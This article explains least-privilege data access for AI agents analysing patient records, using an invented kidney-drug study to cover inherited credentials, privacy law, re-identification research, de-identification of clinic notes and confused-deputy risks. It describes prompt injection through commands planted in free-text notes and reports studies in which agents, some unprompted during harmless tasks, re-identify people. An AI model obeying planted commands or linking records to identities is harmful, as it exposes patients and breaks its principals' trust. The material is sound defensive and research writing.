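# Least-Privilege Data Access for AI Agents Analysing Patient Records

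## Research agents, patient records and permissions

Least-privilege data access means giving each program or person only the data and operations that a task requires. Computer scientists set out the rule in the 1970s for computers that many people shared. It now also applies to AI agents, which research groups use for parts of clinical studies. In these programs, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) carries out a task by operating other software. An agent that estimates the effect of a drug needs patients' records, but those records also contain names, addresses, clinic notes and diagnoses unrelated to the drug. The agent can often read all of this information because nobody has restricted its access.

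### The kidney study

The kidney study is an invented example in which a research group wants to know whether a diabetes drug slows the loss of kidney function over 12 months. The hospital supplies an extract from its record system with one row per patient and 200 fields, or columns, each holding one kind of information. Records are raw clinical data until someone removes or summarises fields. Some fields are direct identifiers, which identify a person on their own, such as the patient's name and medical record number. Others, such as date of birth, sex and postcode, are quasi-identifiers, which can identify a person when combined. The rest are laboratory values, prescriptions, diagnoses and free-text notes.

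In an automated pipeline, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the study into parts and starts a separate sub-agent for each. One sub-agent drafts the analysis plan, which fixes the patient group, variables, outcomes and methods before the analysis begins. Another builds the patient group by searching the extract for people with diabetes who started the drug, finding comparable patients who did not, and dropping anyone without the necessary kidney measurements. The analysis agent then runs the statistics. A checking agent reruns the code, looks for impossible values and makes sure that no table describes so few patients that a reader could recognise one of them. A writing agent turns the checked tables into a paper. Research systems such as CARIS already automate much of this kind of work.

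These jobs need very different data. The planning agent can work from a list of field names, and the writing agent from finished tables. The analysis agent needs patient-level records, but only seven fields: a study code (a number that replaces the medical record number), age band, sex, treatment group, kidney function at the start, kidney function at 12 months, and baseline HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure. With these it can compare the change in kidney function between the two groups and adjust for age, sex and how well the diabetes was controlled at the start. The calculation doesn't use the other 193 fields, which make up 96.5 per cent of the extract.

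### How an agent reads a record

A language model on its own only produces text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. A tool is software that the model can invoke, such as a database query or a program that runs Python code. On each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, the surrounding software executes it, and the result is added to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input. The model then writes its next request based on the enlarged context.

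Suppose the analysis agent asks for the first five rows of the extract to see how the table is laid out, as a human analyst might. A thousand values from five patients, including their names, enter its context. If it instead runs a script that loads the same file and prints only the estimated drug effect, the rows stay out of its context, even though the agent has permission to display them.

Each sub-agent normally has its own context. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its developer documentation that a sub-agent starts without its parent's conversation, receives a written instruction from the parent, and returns only its final message. This keeps the parent's context short, but a person who reads only the parent's answer can't see what the sub-agent read. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the parent's conversation, so if the parent has already displayed patient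 rows, the fork has them in its context from the start.

The software around the model also needs a credential to reach a database, such as a password, key or token that the database accepts as proof of an account. Each account has permissions, which are the operations it may perform on a resource, such as reading one column of one table. When several agents share an account, the credential does not identify which agent sent a query, or for which step of the study.

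Many developers make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) defines the application that runs the agent as the host. The host creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server, and each server offers particular tools or data, such as a hospital's research database. The host also controls the connections, enforces security policy and handles the user's authorisation decisions. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

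Those boundaries separate servers from one another but don't limit how much data a single server can return. A hospital could build a server whose only tool runs any query on all 200 fields, or one whose only tool returns seven fields, and either would fit the architecture.

### Where the access comes from

In a research pipeline, a sub-agent often gets its read access from a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The orchestrator logs in with it, and every sub-agent works under the same login. According to *Agentic AI Security Considerations*, an appendix to a guide on AI research workflows, agents in most current research pipelines present whatever credentials they inherit from the orchestrating software and can reach whatever the account can reach. A shared account needs the combined permissions of every step. In the kidney study, the sub-agent that builds the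 patient group needs diagnoses and prescription dates, so the account must be able to read them, and the analysis agent can then read them too.

A mounted folder does the same without a database. An administrator attaches a directory to the machine where the agents run, and programs there can open the files in it. Folder limits have some value. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was building an index of wildfire resilience on a shared computing system. The team confined its agents to the project's directories and excluded home directories and stored credentials. But it worked only with public data, and planned to keep any sensitive data where the AI tools could not access it. Folder limits are coarse for a hospital extract, because an agent allowed to open the file can read every column in it.

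An agent on a researcher's own computer commonly runs under the researcher's login. King and colleagues warn that agents often inherit the user's permissions and system access. A clinical researcher's login may give access to other studies' extracts, a mailbox and perhaps the live record system. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo add that such an agent can impersonate the user, which undermines any later attempt to establish who did what.

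In all these set-ups the sub-agent has inherited access, meaning that it holds permissions only because its parent, or the account it runs under, holds them. Software defaults also encourage inherited access. A developer who defines a sub-agent in Anthropic's kit without listing its tools gives it every tool available to sub-agents. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described this default more directly, as the sub-agent inheriting all tools from the main thread, including MCP tools. The developer can narrow the set by listing the tools, but has to think of doing so. A sub-agent can also start sub-agents of its own.

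The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and lists unintended role inheritance among the causes of excess access. The agencies advise against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out the kidney study. This guidance is good evidence that broad access is easy to create, but weaker evidence of how many clinical pipelines have it, because none of it is a count of hospitals or research groups.

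Part of the difficulty is that an agent has no settled identity of its own. In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) opened a project on how organisations should identify agents and decide what each may do. Standards are still in preparation, but that does not justify a shared, all-purpose login. NIST points out that developers can already issue tightly scoped credentials that work only for a named service.

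### The principle of least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Levchenko (2017) reproduces their reasons in *Principles*. The rule limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The argument holds even without an attacker, because a competent program can still make a mistake.

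A related rule on the same page, fail-safe defaults, also applies to the 200 fields. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that designers start from no access and list what they permit, rather than start from full access and list what they forbid, because of how each design fails. If the hospital lists the seven permitted fields but forgets one, the analysis stops and somebody notices within minutes. If it lists forbidden fields and forgets the column of clinic notes, the analysis runs normally and the notes stay readable, possibly for years. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object, an idea that zero trust later developed.

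Applying the rule to agents is harder than applying it to ordinary software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. The app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task may change halfway through. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box, but nobody could have written a policy that specific before the request arrived. When the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers. A clinical study is an easier case because its analysis plan names the variables in advance.

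Telling an analysis agent to ignore patients' names is less secure than denying it access to them. The agent may comply nearly every time, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model which correctly refuses improper access 99 per cent of the time still leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit. King and colleagues conclude that the system surrounding the model should enforce the restriction. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, sketch one such arrangement for personal assistants. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a separate component selects the details that a task requires. A temporary agent receives only those details and ends with the task.

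### Four ways excess access does harm

The most obvious harm is error. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting entire datasets. An agent with read-only access can't delete data, but it can still pick the wrong column. A 200-field extract might hold a dozen kidney measurements from different dates and laboratories. An agent that can see all twelve may use the wrong one as its baseline and produce a believable but wrong answer. If it can see only the two it needs, it could still swap them, but it couldn't pick one of the other ten.

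Prompt injection is a danger specific to language models, in which somebody plants a command in a document for an agent to read. It works because a model receives both data and instructions as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Agents cannot simply ignore all instructions found in data because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, they have to follow some of them, such as a tool's documentation. In a hospital extract, planted commands are likely to be in free-text fields such as referral letters, scanned forms and messages from patients. The kidney analysis uses none of these fields, and withholding them removes one route by which a command could reach the analysis agent. Withholding names and addresses also reduces what an attacker could steal if a command did get through.

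Patient data can leak without a mistake in the analysis or an attacker. When an outside company runs the model, it receives every row that enters the context. King and colleagues note that providers may retain text from standard consumer accounts and use it for training, and that legal discovery can reach prompts even under an institutional contract. Running the model on the hospital's own computers avoids sending the data to an outside company, but it doesn't stop logs from storing it. Anthropic's kit, for instance, stores each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file that persists independently of the main conversation. *Agentic AI Security Considerations* recommends recording every input and output of every tool, which is sound advice for an audit but also creates a second copy of whatever the agent read. If the agent could read only seven fields, the copy contains only those fields,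 which are still sensitive even without patients' names.

Unplanned analysis mainly harms the science, and the evidence for this risk comes more from statistics than from reports of agents doing it. An agent with 193 fields it does not need can test whether the drug works better in one district, alongside another medicine, or on an outcome the plan never mentioned. Suppose the drug does nothing and the agent runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the writing agent then receives only the striking result, the paper will report a benefit that does not exist. Unplanned analysis also harms patients, because their records are used to answer a question that nobody approved. Cutting the extract to seven fields removes most of these opportunities, although the agent could still split the results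 by sex or age band and report whichever group looked better.

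## Limiting an analysis agent to the fields its plan needs

Security is one reason to limit the analysis agent in the kidney study to the seven fields it needs. Another is privacy law in the United States and the European Union, which requires hospitals to limit patient data to what is needed for a given purpose. The law sets that limit for people, organisations and whole studies. A pipeline of sub-agents also needs a limit for each sub-agent, which can be taken from the analysis plan.

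### The minimum necessary standard in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how American hospitals and insurers handle identifiable health information. Its minimum necessary standard, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit the information they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose. The standard also applies to business associates, meaning outside companies that handle patient data for a hospital, so a company that runs a language model on patient records under contract with a hospital has the same duty as the hospital.

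eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the online text of the federal regulation, sets out the detailed steps. A hospital must identify the "persons or classes of persons" in its workforce who need patient information, and the categories of information each class needs. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit each class to those categories. It may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the need for all of it. These steps produce something close to a permission table, with a row for each job title and a column for each kind of data. The hospital could add a row for the analysis agent, but the rule doesn't require one because the workforce it describes consists of people.

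The standard has six exemptions, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists in HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. It doesn't apply to:

- requests by, or disclosures to, a health care provider for treatment
- disclosures to the patient
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised
- uses and disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's administrative rules
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
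- uses and disclosures that other laws require

The exemption for authorised uses matters most for research. If every patient in the kidney study signed a HIPAA authorisation, the minimum necessary standard would not apply to anything the authorisation covered, and a broadly worded form could cover all 200 fields. But a study of old records often includes thousands of patients whom nobody can realistically ask. HHS's *Research Uses and Disclosures* explains that an ethics committee (an Institutional Review Board) or a Privacy Board can then waive the need for authorisation. The minimum necessary standard applies under a waiver, but the hospital may reasonably rely on the waiver documents as evidence that the researcher has asked for no more than the study needs, or it may reach its own view. Either way, the hospital is deciding on a request for data, normally before the analysis starts. Once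 it has released a 200-field extract on this basis, the rule contains no further test of which sub-agent reads which column.

Researchers can also ask for a limited data set, from which the hospital has removed 16 kinds of direct identifier. It may still include full dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient signs a data use agreement, promising not to identify anyone and to ensure that any "agents" who receive the data accept the same restrictions. In the regulation, "agents" are people and firms acting for the recipient. A software agent cannot enter into an agreement, so a researcher who wants to keep that promise has to build the restrictions into the system.

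HHS interprets the standard in terms of staff roles. Its *Minimum Necessary* describes the basic duty as limiting access to workforce members who need it for their roles, and the department's longer explanation, written in 2002 and revised in 2003, adds that "Case-by-case review of each use is not required." The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, made updating the guidance its overarching recommendation in a letter (NCVHS, 2016), well before hospitals had to consider AI agents.

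### Data minimisation and research permits in Europe

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing, a principle known as data minimisation. Article 25 applies the same principle to default settings, including how accessible the data are, and is the part of the GDPR closest to a limit on inherited access. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* contrasts HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers with the GDPR's broad definition of personal data, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. The seven-column kidney table is still personal data in the hospital's hands while the hospital keeps a key that connects study codes to patients, so the hospital still has to justify the other columns after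 removing the names.

The European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation from 2025, enforces data minimisation through a permit system. Its rules on research and other secondary uses apply from 26 March 2029, according to *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a flyer from the Portuguese health agency SPMS. Under the regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, researchers apply to a health data access body. They describe the purpose and the data, including the data's scope and time range, and name each person who would have access. The access body may provide only the data the purpose requires, and it must supply anonymised data if those are enough. Researchers who show that anonymised data are not enough can receive pseudonymised data, in which codes replace identities and only the access body or a trusted third party can reverse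 the codes.

The resulting permit specifies the categories and format of the data, the authorised people, the duration and the tools available. Researchers work inside a secure processing environment, under individual user identities, and may download only non-personal results. The operator keeps access logs for at least a year. A researcher who extracts personal data, or tries to re-identify anyone, risks a fine of up to €20 million or, for a business, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

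These rules are much more specific than HIPAA's, but a permit covers a whole project, so it can have the same weakness as a shared account. If every sub-agent ran under the lead researcher's identity, the analysis agent could read the diagnoses meant for building the patient group without violating the permit. The EHDS restricts entry to natural persons listed in the permit and doesn't specify how this applies to software acting for them. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set technical requirements for these environments, including the tools that researchers may use, and could address agents in those requirements.

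None of these laws expressly requires a hospital to check each read by each agent. In *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026) describe the EU's treatment of agents as still preliminary and propose something close to such a check for regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the testing of AI systems. They want each access to a clinical record logged with a purpose, a non-human identity for the agent and a responsible person or organisation. Unnecessary access would trigger the same kind of review as unjustified access by a member of staff. These logs would reveal excess access afterwards but would not prevent it.

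### Turning the plan into permissions

A hospital can use the analysis plan to decide in advance which fields the agent may access. Staff list every variable the planned statistics use, including those for secondary analyses and checks, and trace each one to its source fields. They then ask whether a less detailed version of each field would be enough. For example, an analysis that adjusts for age doesn't need a date of birth.

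| Variable in the plan | Source in the hospital extract | What the analysis agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Medical record number | Random study code |
| Age | Date of birth and study start date | Ten-year age band |
| Sex | Sex | Sex |
| Treatment | Drug names and prescription dates | Treatment or comparison group |
| Kidney function at the start | Dated laboratory results | One value |
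| Kidney function at 12 months | Dated laboratory results | One value |
| Baseline HbA1c | Dated laboratory results | One value |

The sub-agent that builds the patient group needs the fields in the middle column. It does the date arithmetic, picks the right laboratory results and writes a new table with the seven columns listed on the right. The hospital then gives the analysis agent permission to read only that table. The planning agent can draft the list of fields, but a person should approve it, since an agent that can edit its own list can give itself more access.

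HIPAA permits a study code in de-identified data only if the hospital doesn't derive it from information about the patient, so the code can be a random number but not a scrambled version of the medical record number. Some projects encode personal details so that they can match a patient across several databases. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (Eliazar, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy risk of sharing these codes alongside demographic data. The kidney study doesn't need such codes because it uses only one hospital's records.

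Let R be the set of fields that a step requires and G the set that the agent can read. The excess access is G − R, the fields that the agent can read but doesn't need. If the analysis agent inherits full access to the extract, G has 200 fields and R has seven, so the excess is 193. The planning and writing agents need no patient-level fields, so the same login gives each an excess of 200. R − G contains the fields that the agent needs but cannot read. If it isn't empty, the analysis fails and someone has to correct the list.

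Counting columns understates how much unneeded data the agent receives, because it counts a date of birth the same as an age band and ignores rows. Suppose the extract covers 50,000 patients and only 4,000 of them qualify for the study. The full table holds 10 million values (50,000 patients × 200 columns), but the analysis needs only 28,000 (4,000 × 7), or 0.28 per cent. The hospital can also restrict dates, so that the agent receives one kidney measurement from around the start and one from around month 12 instead of ten years of laboratory history.

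These reductions can distort the analysis if they are chosen without considering the statistics. A ten-year band treats patients aged 61 and 69 as the same age, although kidney function tends to fall with age. If the treated patients are older than the others within each band, adjusting for the band leaves some of the effect of age in the result. The plan might then call for age in whole years, which gives patients less privacy. Patients who died within the year have no 12-month measurement, and dropping them could also bias the comparison if more of them were in one treatment group. The sub-agent that builds the patient group can report how many people it excluded from each treatment group, and why, without passing on their records.

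### Databases that check the purpose of a query

In 2002 Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed Hippocratic databases, named after the doctors' oath, which tie access to a stated purpose. Such a database stores a privacy policy alongside the data, recording which fields may be used for each purpose, who may use them and how long the database may keep them. Users declare a purpose with each query, and the database checks it against the policy. A query for "billing" could return an address that the same person couldn't obtain for "research".

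Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li developed a more detailed scheme, purpose-based access control, in 2005. It labels data with permitted and prohibited purposes, arranges purposes in a hierarchy from general to specific, and allows access only when the purpose of the request is compatible with the labels. Bertino and Li also co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' paper on applying least privilege to AI agents.

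The hard part of these systems is establishing a query's real purpose. A clerk can declare "research" and then look up a neighbour, and the database can't directly detect this. A pipeline makes the problem a little easier, because an ordinary program can attach the purpose when it starts each sub-agent, and the approved plan defines exactly which fields that purpose covers. "Kidney study, main analysis", for example, covers seven fields. A purpose check still only limits which values the agent receives, and doesn't control what the agent does with them.

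### Why removing names is not enough

A simpler policy would remove names and record numbers and let the analysis agent read everything else. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method works roughly this way. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including contact details, all parts of dates except the year, and most geographic detail below the level of a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small and document why. Data that pass either test no longer count as identifiable health information, so the minimum necessary standard no longer applies. In the kidney study, most of the 200 fields could remain after Safe Harbor removal.

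Researchers have known for decades that the surviving fields can identify people in combination. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney calculated that postcode, sex and date of birth alone singled out 87 per cent of the US population. A later analysis of the same 1990 census put the figure at 61 per cent (cited in Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*). Washington State's hospital discharge records contained no names or addresses but did include the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients (43 per cent) to their records (cited in Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*). *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*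 (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimated with a statistical model that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset.

In one older experiment, removing a few demographic fields made people much harder to reidentify but did not eliminate the risk. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* used a US health survey in which participants had worn activity monitors. A machine-learning program tried to match each adult's data from some days of the week with the same adult's data from other days. With the full set of demographic fields, it matched 94.9 per cent of adults in one run. With only age and sex alongside the activity data, it matched 32.0 per cent.

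Weatherhead and colleagues measured how quickly ordinary clinical facts single out a patient. They used k-anonymity, where k is the number of records sharing a combination of values, so a patient with k = 1 is unique. They drew 5,000 patients from a synthetic population of 133,262 and revealed up to 11 facts about each, none of them on the Safe Harbor list. These included age by decade, sex, race, marital status, main diagnosis, main medication and the year of the first visit. Age alone left a typical patient among about 13,700 others. With all 11 facts revealed, 79.9 per cent of patients were in groups of fewer than five and 64.6 per cent were unique. The researchers had in mind a doctor who describes a patient to a chatbot bit by bit, but the final figures depend only on which facts are revealed, so they also apply to an agent that receives all 11 columns at once. However, the figures measure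 uniqueness in a synthetic population, and an attacker would still need another source linking those facts to a name.

The seven-field table has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If each kidney measurement has about 60 plausible whole-number values and HbA1c has about 50, there are about 180,000 possible combinations (60 × 60 × 50) for 4,000 patients. Some combinations are much more common than others, but many patients will have one that no other patient shares. To name them, an attacker would need their laboratory results from another source. Few outsiders have those, whereas a neighbour might well know someone's age, district and date of admission, or a newspaper might have reported them. Limiting the fields makes re-identification harder, but the hospital still has to treat the table as confidential.

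Language models have made it easier to identify people from text stripped of identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave widely available agents with web search a set of interviews in which scientists discussed their use of AI. The publisher had removed identifying details, but the agents linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the speaker. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a larger set of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities the researchers knew. The five best set-ups identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of these people. Three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 per cent without web search, using what they had learned in training, so disconnecting an agent from the internet doesn't remove the risk completely. Wen and Li then masked names of people, places and organisations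 in a sample of the interviews that agents had identified. At least one agent still identified 85.3 per cent of them. The people in this test had volunteered their identities on Reddit and had public web pages, so they were much easier to find than most patients.

Those agents had instructions to identify someone. For an analysis agent, it matters more whether identification can happen during ordinary work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one from an auxiliary source, with exactly one person in both. They asked three models a harmless question that required both tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Without being asked to, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of clue, o4-mini in 25 to 50 per cent and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 per cent.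 A privacy instruction reduced each model's average to 7 per cent or less, but the models also completed fewer of the harmless tasks.

Ko and colleagues also repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Given two slightly altered ratings from one of 1,000 users, GPT-5 identified the user 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for the original hand-built method and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them identified the user at least 97 per cent of the time. The agent's advantage over the original method therefore depended on the model and on how few ratings it had.

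The experiment with paired tables used ten records per table and 20 cases for each type of clue, so its percentages don't predict what would happen in a hospital with 50,000 patients. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a way to forecast accuracy in large populations from small experiments, but nobody appears to have applied it to agents working with clinical data. Ko and colleagues do show that a model can link a person across two sources as a by-product of analysis, and an agent with seven fields and no second table has much less to link.

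### Research that cannot name its fields in advance

Some researchers will object that they don't know which fields they need until they have looked at the data. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents in general, hand-written access rules soon become inadequate when plans change with new facts. A component of their design learns from the results of earlier tasks which details to release. If a release seems to carry more privacy risk than benefit, the agent may have to ask the user for a justification. This step would suit a clinical study well. Learning the rules from task success is riskier there, because almost any extra variable can make a statistical model fit slightly better, which is a poor reason to open another column of patient records.

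Researchers and the planning agent can explore a good deal before the analysis agent reads any patient-level data. Besides field names, the planning agent can use field descriptions and counts of missing values. HIPAA lets researchers examine records on the hospital's premises to prepare for a study, provided they don't remove the information. The EHDS lets researchers request anonymised statistics through a separate procedure, without access to the underlying records.

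If the researchers later need a new field, they can amend the plan. Suppose the first results show kidney function falling faster than expected in treated patients, and a clinician suspects that a blood-pressure medicine explains it. In the amendment, the researchers would name one extra variable (whether the patient was taking that medicine at the start), give the reason and record which results they had already seen. After a person approves it, the hospital adds the column and issues a new, possibly temporary, grant for eight fields. R and G have each grown by one field, so the excess is still zero. Readers of the paper can also see from the dated amendment that this analysis came after the first result and should be treated as exploratory.

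Limiting the agent's fields can delay a study that later needs another one. The EHDS requires a formal request to amend a permit, and that clause sets no deadline for the answer. A decision on a new permit can take three months, which can be extended by another three. Researchers can avoid some of this delay by applying for every field the study may plausibly need, perhaps 30, and giving the analysis agent only seven of them at first. Adding an eighth from within the 30 would then require approval inside the project but no new permit. If the approver agrees to every request without reading it, the procedure will document the agent's access well but do little to limit it.

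This reply is weaker for research that searches for patterns without a prior hypothesis. A team that wants to screen every laboratory value, diagnosis and prescription for early signs of kidney failure needs most of the extract, so R is large and least privilege allows a large G. The hospital can still withhold names, addresses and free text, limit the dates and replace exact birthdays with ages. But it cannot cut 200 fields to seven, so it has to rely more on controls over where the agent runs and which results may leave that environment.

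### Clinical notes

Field permissions are reliable only if each field contains roughly what its name suggests, and free-text fields can contain much more. An agent with permission to read a column called "clinic note" can read everything in it, which may include the patient's name, a daughter's phone number, an employer and a diagnosis unrelated to the kidneys.

The main kidney analysis doesn't use notes, but suppose the researchers want to adjust for smoking and the hospital records it only in text. Before the analysis, they can have a separate extraction agent read each patient's notes and return one of three values: smoker, non-smoker or unknown. An ordinary program rejects any other output, such as a patient's name. The analysis agent receives the accepted values as a new column and never sees the notes. If the extraction agent has no other tools, a command planted in a note can at worst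 produce a wrong value.

This protects the analysis agent, but the extraction agent still reads everything. The hospital could first try to remove identifiers from the notes, which software now does fairly well. Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which trained staff had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which performed best overall, removed 96.0 per cent of them. Stanford's purpose-built system TiDE removed 75.9 per cent, but it ran without the list of known patient details that it normally uses. Sonnet still missed 211 identifiers, about two per note. Dates made up 72 per cent of the identifiers, which raised the models' overall scores, and even the best models found only 50 to 78 per cent of unusual identifiers such as pager codes.

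Of the 211 missed identifiers, 61 were local terms, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of one of its buildings, which a general list of identifiers doesn't mention. When the researchers named these categories in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61. The staff who marked the notes had missed identifiers too. The models had removed 414 items that the staff had not marked, and when an expert reviewed 49 of these, all 49 were real identifiers. If trained reviewers working from an agreed list miss identifiers, a hospital has no fully reliable way to confirm that a set of notes contains none.

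A tool that works in one hospital may also fail in another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39 per cent of the names in a set of nursing notes, where simple dictionary tools found 97 per cent. It also says that data use agreements and hospital policies often prohibit sending notes to models hosted by outside companies, which rules out some of the strongest models. Tools can also remove too much. In the Texas test, DeepSeek V3.2 found more identifiers than Sonnet (98.3 per cent) but made 2,264 apparently unnecessary deletions, compared with Sonnet's 679. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) treats the loss of clinical information through de-identification as a separate thing to measure.

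Extraction can also introduce errors. If the extraction agent mistakes "father smoked" for "smokes", the analysis agent receives a wrong value and has no note to check it against. A person with permission to read the notes can compare a random sample with the extracted column and estimate the error rate, which the paper should report. The extraction agent's access is harder to reduce. A search for words such as "smoker" and "cigarettes" could limit the agent to relevant sentences, but it would miss unusual wording and could still pick up a name in the same sentence.

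## Why a list of approved methods fails when raw data can be read

A hospital could restrict what the analysis agent does with columns instead of withholding them. An allowlist of methods names the only statistical functions or tools that the agent may use. For the kidney study, it might contain counts, means, standard deviations and linear regression. The list rules out unsuitable statistics, such as a test that treats two measurements from one patient as if they came from two patients. It is also meant to keep the agent from testing outcomes outside the plan and to exclude operations that disclose individual patients' data, such as printing a patient's row.

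But permission to use a method doesn't determine which data the agent uses it on. The agent could run an approved linear regression on the change in kidney function, as planned, or on hospital admissions, which nobody planned to study. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) makes the same point about email, where permission to use a mail tool doesn't determine which mail the agent sends. A regression program also has to load a file before it computes anything, and it can load 200 columns when the analysis needs only seven. How well the list protects patients therefore depends on what enforces it and what the agent can read by other routes.

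### Case 1: the list is only an instruction

In the simplest arrangement, the hospital writes the list into the agent's prompt and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. The agent can still open the whole extract, and a fault in the data may lead it to read raw records. Laboratories sometimes report a very low kidney result as "<15" instead of a number. If the regression fails on such a value, the agent may print 20 full rows to find the cause. The instruction covered statistics, but it is unclear whether it also covered debugging.

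A command planted in a clinic note could also override the instruction. Wei and Xiong treat this as a failure of access control, because a document that should only inform the agent ends up changing what the agent may do. Like King and colleagues, they want the limits enforced outside the model. They support this with a formal model and five results, each proved under stated assumptions, but they have not measured how such a system performs in use. The instruction is still worth writing because it gives the agent the researchers' planned methods and lets a reviewer check the code against them.

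### Case 2: the tool enforces the list, but the agent can read the files

Suppose the hospital enforces the list in software by giving the agent a statistics tool that accepts four commands and rejects everything else. The agent can also run Python, which it uses to reshape tables and draw figures, and the folder containing the extract is still attached to its machine. A three-line script can therefore open the file and print every diagnosis without going through the statistics tool.

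The script works because of ambient authority, the permissions a program gets automatically from the account it runs under. When the script asks to open a file, an ordinary operating system checks whether the account may read it. The script doesn't have to state which permission it is using, or for which task. An analysis agent with inherited access can therefore use all of the shared account's permissions for any request, whatever the statistics tool allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, cites leakage of ambient authority as a recurring risk, along with tools that have more privileges than they need.

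Detaching the folder and leaving the agent with only the tool closes the direct route to the raw data, but the tool may still expose data the agent shouldn't see. If the tool's account can read the whole extract and the tool accepts any file or column name, the agent can request a count of patients by postcode. Counting is an approved method, so the tool reads the postcode column with its own permissions and returns the counts.

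Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in the system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

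Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the system directory, with no way to specify which one to use. Checking file names would not have been a good fix because the directory held other sensitive files, more might be added later, and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

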